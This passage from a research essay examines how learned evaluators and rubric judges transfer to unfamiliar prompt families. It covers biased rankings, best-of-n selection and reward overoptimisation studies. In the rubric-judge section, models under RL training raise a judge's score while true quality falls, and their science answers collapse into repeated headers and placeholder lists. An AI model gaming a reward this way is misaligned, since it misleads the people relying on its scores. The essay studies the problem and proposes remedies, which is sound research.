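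A developer could therefore correctly report a loss of 0.2 points or 42 points for the same evaluator, depending on what was new about the prompts.

### Comparing the losses

Raw losses on different measures aren't comparable, since random guessing scores 50% on pairwise accuracy and much less on a choice among five labels. The last column of the next table therefore shows the share of an evaluator's advantage over chance on familiar prompts that was lost on unseen ones. For example, an evaluator that falls from 90% to 70% pairwise accuracy has lost half of its 40-point advantage. For the science questions, "chance" is the score from always giving the most common label, and it differs slightly between the three test sets. SoftCardinality's advantage over chance fell from 0.277 on familiar questions to 0.253 on unseen ones, a loss of 9%.

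| Evaluator | What was new | Measure | Familiar | Unseen | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, four reward models | Prompts from the same collection | Pairwise accuracy | 83.8% | 83.6% | 1% |
| SoftCardinality, in Dzikovska and colleagues | Science questions | Weighted F1 | 0.537 | 0.492 | 9% |
| SoftCardinality, in Dzikovska and colleagues | Science modules | Weighted F1 | 0.537 | 0.471 | 20% |
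| Razin and colleagues, explicit models trained on chat | Mathematics and code | Pairwise accuracy | 75.2% | 62.1% | 52% |
| Johnson and Abshire | Microscope tests | ROC-AUC | 0.78 | 0.55 | 82% |
| CoMeT, in Dzikovska and colleagues | Science questions | Weighted F1 | 0.598 | 0.299 | 82% |
| Krack and colleagues | A robot task | Pairwise accuracy | 93% | 51% | 98% |
| CoMeT, in Dzikovska and colleagues | Science modules | Weighted F1 | 0.598 | 0.252 | 99% |
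| Razin and colleagues, explicit models trained on mathematics | Chat and code | Pairwise accuracy | 97.1% | 50.5% | 99% |

An average of the last column would be meaningless, because the rows are not a random sample of evaluators or of new prompts. They also leave out cases where accuracy was higher on the unseen prompts. For example, the implicit models that Razin and colleagues trained on chat did better on mathematics and code than on new chat examples, presumably because pairs with a correct answer are easier to judge. Such differences in difficulty affect every row to an unknown extent, because none of these experiments also trained an evaluator on the unseen family to measure what accuracy was possible there.

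The loss in accuracy varies partly because the correct judgement changes more for some new prompts than for others. New prompts from the same collection need the same kinds of judgement as the old ones, and the loss is close to zero. When the goal changes from opening a drawer to closing it, an image that was correctly judged a success should now be judged a failure.

The evaluator's design also matters, and the best evidence comes from the science questions. SoftCardinality lost 9% of its advantage on unseen questions, while CoMeT lost 82%. Both faced the same questions with the same labels, so the distance between familiar and unseen questions can't explain the difference. The essay scorers of Ridley and colleagues differed just as widely on the same held-out questions, depending on whether they relied on words or on general features. A prompt family therefore has no fixed transfer gap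 that the publisher could look up, because the gap also depends on what the evaluator has learned to use.

The range of the training data is probably a third influence, as the contrast between Razin and colleagues' chat and mathematics models suggests. The underlying language model may matter too. Gemma succeeded after training on two essay questions, whereas the networks of 2020 would probably not have, because they had far less general knowledge of language. But neither comparison isolates the cause, because the datasets and other conditions also differ.

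### An experiment that would settle more

None of these experiments varies the number of training families while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. Doing so would directly test whether variety improves transfer, as the statistical argument about families implies.

Suppose a laboratory collects labelled pairs from 48 prompt families and sets 16 families aside for testing. It trains evaluators on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the remaining families, always with 3,200 pairs in total, so an evaluator trained on 32 families gets 100 pairs from each. All the evaluators share the same starting language model and training recipe, and the same models write the responses in every family. Since one training family may happen to resemble the test families, the laboratory repeats the training for each number of families with several random choices of families.

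The main result would be a graph of accuracy on the 16 unseen families against the number of training families. It needs two other lines for comparison. One is accuracy on new prompts from the training families, which shows whether spreading the labels over more families makes the evaluator less accurate on those families. The other is the accuracy of evaluators trained on 3,200 pairs from the test families, using different prompts from those in the test. This shows how hard the test families are, so that low accuracy on a hard family isn't mistaken for a failure to transfer.

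If accuracy on unseen families rises close to that last line, the publisher should spread its labelling budget over as many kinds of document as it can. If it rises but levels off well below the line, variety helps, but each new family also needs its own labels. A flat curve would be evidence against the statistical argument, at least for the families tested, and for the pessimistic view of how these evaluators learn. The laboratory could then repeat the experiment, keeping the families fixed and varying the number of models that write the responses, to see which kind of variety helps more.

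Sixteen test families should be enough for a useful answer. If accuracy varies between families with a standard deviation of ten points, the average over 16 has a standard error of 2.5 points. A comparison between two evaluators on the same 16 families would be more precise, because a hard family lowers both scores.

A researcher could run a small version of this experiment on SciEntsBank, whose answers are already labelled. Its training set has almost 5,000 answers from 12 modules. The researcher could train one marker on 300 answers from one large module and another on 25 answers from each of the 12, then test both on the three held-out modules. Three test modules are too few for a firm conclusion.

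## Whether the loss matters when an evaluator is used

How the publisher uses the scores determines whether a loss of accuracy on contracts leads it to wrong decisions. An evaluator may grade individual contract summaries badly but still pick the better of two summarisers. Another may grade them fairly well but be a poor target for training.

### Grading a stream of responses

Suppose the publisher uses its evaluator to accept or reject every summary before a customer sees it. If s is the share of summaries that come from familiar prompt families, then

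overall accuracy = s × A_familiar + (1 − s) × A_unseen

where the two A's are the evaluator's accuracies on familiar and unseen families. Take invented values of 0.85 and 0.65. When 90% of the summaries are familiar, overall accuracy is 0.83. If customers start uploading more contracts and the familiar share falls to 50%, it drops to 0.75. The reported test score stays at 0.85, because the publisher measured it on familiar families.

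With these values, accuracy falls by two points for every tenth of the stream that is unfamiliar, so a publisher with very few contracts could ignore the gap if it cared only about overall accuracy. But when contracts are a tenth of the stream, they account for about a fifth of the errors. If an error on a contract costs ten times as much as one on a news article, contracts account for 72% of the total cost of errors.

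A change in the mix can also produce a false trend. In the earlier example, the evaluator's scores implied that 80% of contract summaries were acceptable, when the corrected figure was 68%. Suppose the evaluator is right on average about news summaries, 75% of which are acceptable. As the share of contracts grows from 10% to 50%, the average score rises from 75.5% to 77.5%, while the true share of acceptable summaries falls from 74.3% to 71.5%. The publisher would think its summaries were improving, unless it corrected the average with fresh labels.

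### Ranking two systems

Now suppose the publisher wants to know which of two summarisers, X and Y, is better on contracts, and runs both on the same documents. Lawyers would accept 70% of X's summaries and 66% of Y's. If the evaluator's estimates are 12 points too high for both, it reports 82% and 78%, and X still wins by four points. But perhaps Y writes fluent summaries that leave out awkward clauses, and the evaluator overrates Y by 15 points and X by only 5. It then reports 75% for X and 81% for Y, and the publisher picks the wrong one. In general,

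reported difference = true difference + (bias for X − bias for Y)

Running both systems on more contracts doesn't help, because it only makes the publisher more certain of the wrong answer.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether an evaluator is biased towards one system. Suppose lawyers prefer X's summary to Y's in 60% of pairs, and an evaluator agrees with them 60% of the time, whichever summary they prefer. It will prefer X in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of pairs, so with enough pairs it will correctly identify X as the better system. Now suppose lawyers prefer X in 54% of pairs, and a different evaluator agrees with them on 90% of pairs, but all its errors favour Y. It will prefer X in only 44% of pairs, so it will probably identify the wrong system despite being more accurate.

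A new prompt family can create this kind of bias even if the evaluator treats style exactly as before. If fluent summaries are usually complete in news but not in contracts, an evaluator that rewards fluency will favour the more fluent system on contracts whether or not that system is better. The bias differed between systems on Fiedler's biology questions, where both judges ranked the less accurate language model above the more accurate one.

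### Selecting the highest score

In best-of-n sampling, a summary can get the highest score because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so selection favours the evaluator's errors along with quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case, in which a response's score is its quality plus an independent error. If both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, then

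expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance. In an invented example, the publisher picks the best of 16 summaries, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator's errors are twice as large on contracts as on news.

| | News | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the errors | 1 | 2 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 75% | 65% |
| Expected score of the selected summary | 2.50 | 3.95 |
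| Expected quality of the selected summary | 1.25 | 0.79 |

The selected contract summary scores higher than the selected news summary but is worse, so a publisher who looked only at the scores would conclude that selection worked better on contracts. The selected contract summary is still better than an average one, which has a quality of 0. The ten-point loss in pairwise accuracy removed a little over a third of the benefit of selection.

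In this simple case, choosing from more summaries never makes the expected result worse, but Gao and colleagues found that in practice it can. Their paper was the first scaling study of overoptimisation, the point at which pushing an evaluator's score higher makes the responses worse. Human labels for so many measurements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then used these either for best-of-n sampling or to train a language model by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

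They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. The gold score, counted from its starting value, followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores began to fall at a greater distance.

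They attribute most of the fall to a response shift, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. The curves are averages over a broad range of instructions, so they don't show when the peak would come on an unfamiliar prompt family such as contracts. It would plausibly come sooner if the evaluator starts with larger errors there.

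The publisher also can't use them to work out how many labels to buy. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. More data helped after that, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes.

If the publisher retrains the reward model on fresh labels k times during reinforcement learning, the formula predicts that the final gold score will rise by β × d × ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

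Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

### Training against a rubric judge

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar rise and fall on prompts that were new to the language model they were training. Each training prompt had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a response met. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model rather than a trained reward model, marked which criteria each response met.

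They trained Qwen3 language models with up to eight billion parameters on medical and science prompts. Every 20 steps, they tested the medical model on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, which has rubrics written by doctors, and the science model on prompts from ResearchQA. They report results for the 368 ResearchQA prompts that weren't in the training data. The training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and more expensive model, marked the same responses against the same criteria. The training judge's score is the proxy, and Sonnet's verdicts served as gold labels.

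In the largest medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising, to 72%. In science, the gold score fell by more than 21 points between its peak and step 600. By then, the science model's responses all reached the length limit and were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists.

Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, usually 30% to 50% of the criteria. They score all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards are comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening with a tidy list, then earns a reward only some of the time. The table gives results for the eight-billion-parameter models. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the proxy column is the gold score plus the reported gap between the judges.

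| Training | Peak gold score | Late gold score | Late proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 68.5% |
| Medical, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 68.5% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 87.6% |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% | 86.9% |

The science rows also show a real bias in ranking. The gold judge put the model trained with dropout seven points ahead, but the training judge put it slightly behind. A developer who used the training judge to choose between the two would have picked the worse model.

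Dropout reduced the damage but did not prevent it, as the gold score in science still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary science run near its peak would have given a better model than either run produced by the end, but a developer can find the peak only by collecting gold labels during training.

The medical gains are less certain, because nearly every result comes from a single run. With the four-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria gave a late gold score of 26.2%, compared with 23.2% for ordinary training. When Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated the dropout run, it scored 23.1%, so the whole gain may have been chance. The seven-point gain in science is larger than the difference between the two dropout runs.

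The experiment doesn't measure a transfer gap for the judge, because the gold scores cover only the new prompts. We can't tell whether the training judge was equally wrong about responses to the training prompts. The prompts were also new to the language model, which may have kept writing good answers to the training prompts while its answers to new ones got worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because the training judge gave the worse answers higher scores. The gold judge is also a language model, and a bias that grew as the responses changed could make one score rise while the other fell, though a constant bias couldn't.

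### Whether benchmark scores predict usefulness

Developers usually choose an evaluator by its accuracy on a benchmark, which makes sense only if that accuracy predicts how well the evaluator works in use. An average over many kinds of prompt can hide large differences between them. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators on 49 scenarios, using prompts from real users and responses from 14 language models. GPT-4 supplied the gold labels, which agreed with human annotators on 75% to 78% of a sample.

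The leading evaluators were fairly consistent across tasks when they judged helpfulness, but much less so when they judged harmlessness. In scenarios involving sex, some were right more than 70% of the time and others did worse than chance. All of them were weak on privacy and intellectual property. The benchmark doesn't record which scenarios each evaluator had trained on, so these differences can't be treated as transfer gaps, but they would matter to anyone who chose an evaluator by its average score.

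Zhou and colleagues also report that, among the top ten evaluators, those that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, with a correlation of −0.57. They read this as a trade-off between the two goals. The negative correlation may come from looking only at the top ten, since an evaluator that is weak on one goal has to be strong on the other to be included. Across all 19 evaluators in their results, the rank correlation is about +0.67.

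Zhou and colleagues then checked whether their benchmark predicted success in best-of-n sampling. They had each reward model choose among five responses to prompts from other benchmarks, and compared the models' ranking on those benchmarks with the ranking on their own. The correlations were positive, and generally stronger when their benchmark required the evaluator to place one response above several others than when it used pairs. The older RewardBench predicted the results poorly. However, the main results include only eight reward models that output a score. With eight models, a correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9.

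Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues had far more evaluators to compare. Their benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of the benchmark, the evaluator picks the one correct response out of four. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench. This drop isn't a transfer gap, because a choice of four is harder than a choice of two, the questions are meant to be harder, and new prompts needn't come from new families.

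Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks, covering skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. The correlation between a reward model's score on *RewardBench 2* and its success at choosing was 0.87. The 113 models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the result doesn't show that the benchmark can separate the best few.

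Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model against 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before this training, and reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to a similar level, around 60. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models.

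Two kinds of mismatch mattered more than benchmark accuracy. The gains dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different line of language models than the language model being trained. They also dropped when the reward model had learned from one collection of preference data and the language model trained on prompts from another. The second result is the most direct evidence here that unfamiliar prompts make an evaluator less useful, but it isn't conclusive because the two collections may also differ in their responses and labels. Malik and colleagues also found that the first mismatch had the stronger effect.

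### A claim about out-of-domain accuracy

If unfamiliar prompts matter this much, accuracy on unfamiliar data should predict usefulness better than accuracy on familiar data. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) make this claim about reward models for generated video in *SoliReward*. They write that in-domain accuracy is not enough to indicate later performance and that out-of-domain accuracy is "a more robust predictor". They cite earlier work to support the importance of out-of-domain tests but report no correlation of their own.

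Their experiments support only the first half of the claim. They trained reward models in several ways and used each to improve the same video generator. One comparison added pairs of equally good videos to the training data to teach the reward model to score them alike. Another added a penalty that pushed the model towards pass-or-fail verdicts. The last two columns are independent measures of the generated videos, and higher is better on both.

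| Training of the reward model | Accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pairs | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| With added ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| With added ties, ablation run | 78.5% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| With added ties and pass-or-fail penalty | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.115 |

Reward models with almost the same accuracy led to clearly different videos. Lian and colleagues suggest that the size of the score gaps matters as well as their direction, since the pass-or-fail penalty shrank the average gap by about a fifth. But they don't report out-of-domain accuracy separately for these comparisons, so readers can't check whether that measure would have predicted the results better.

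Both accuracies can be matched with a later result, human fidelity, for three other reward models, if the separate tables cover the same models. In-domain accuracy was 54.4%, 75.4% and 78.5%, out-of-domain accuracy was 71.6%, 78.5% and 80.1%, and human fidelity was 0.870, 0.886 and 0.900. Both accuracies rank the models in the same order as human fidelity, so these results can't show which accuracy predicts it better. Even a strong correlation would be little evidence about new prompt families, because "out-of-domain" here refers mainly to videos from other generators, which is a shift in responses.

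### Measuring both accuracies and the outcome

To settle whether the transfer gap matters, researchers would need to measure many evaluators' accuracy on familiar families, accuracy on unseen families, and performance in actual use, scored with gold labels. In the publisher's case, they would train perhaps 60 evaluators on different mixtures of documents that exclude contracts. Each evaluator would choose the best of 16 summaries for each contract in a shared set, and lawyers would judge the chosen summaries without knowing which evaluator had picked them.

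If accuracy on news predicted the lawyers' verdicts as well as accuracy on contracts did, the publisher could choose its evaluator using the labels it already has. If accuracy on contracts predicted them much better, the publisher would need contract labels before choosing. Testing this requires evaluators that differ in how well they transfer from news to contracts. Otherwise the two accuracies would rise and fall together and predict the verdicts about equally well. The science-question markers of 2013 differed in how well they transferred.

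The judges of the outcome must not favour fluent summaries, or evaluators with the same bias would appear useful. The researchers should also repeat the test with reinforcement learning, since an evaluator accurate enough to choose among 16 summaries may not be accurate enough for training.

Malik and colleagues already have much of what a first version would need. They trained many of their reward models themselves on two known collections of preference data, and they have best-of-16 results on questions that mostly have checkable answers. They could measure each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from its own collection and on pairs from the other one, then see which accuracy better predicts how well the model chooses responses to prompts like those in the other collection.
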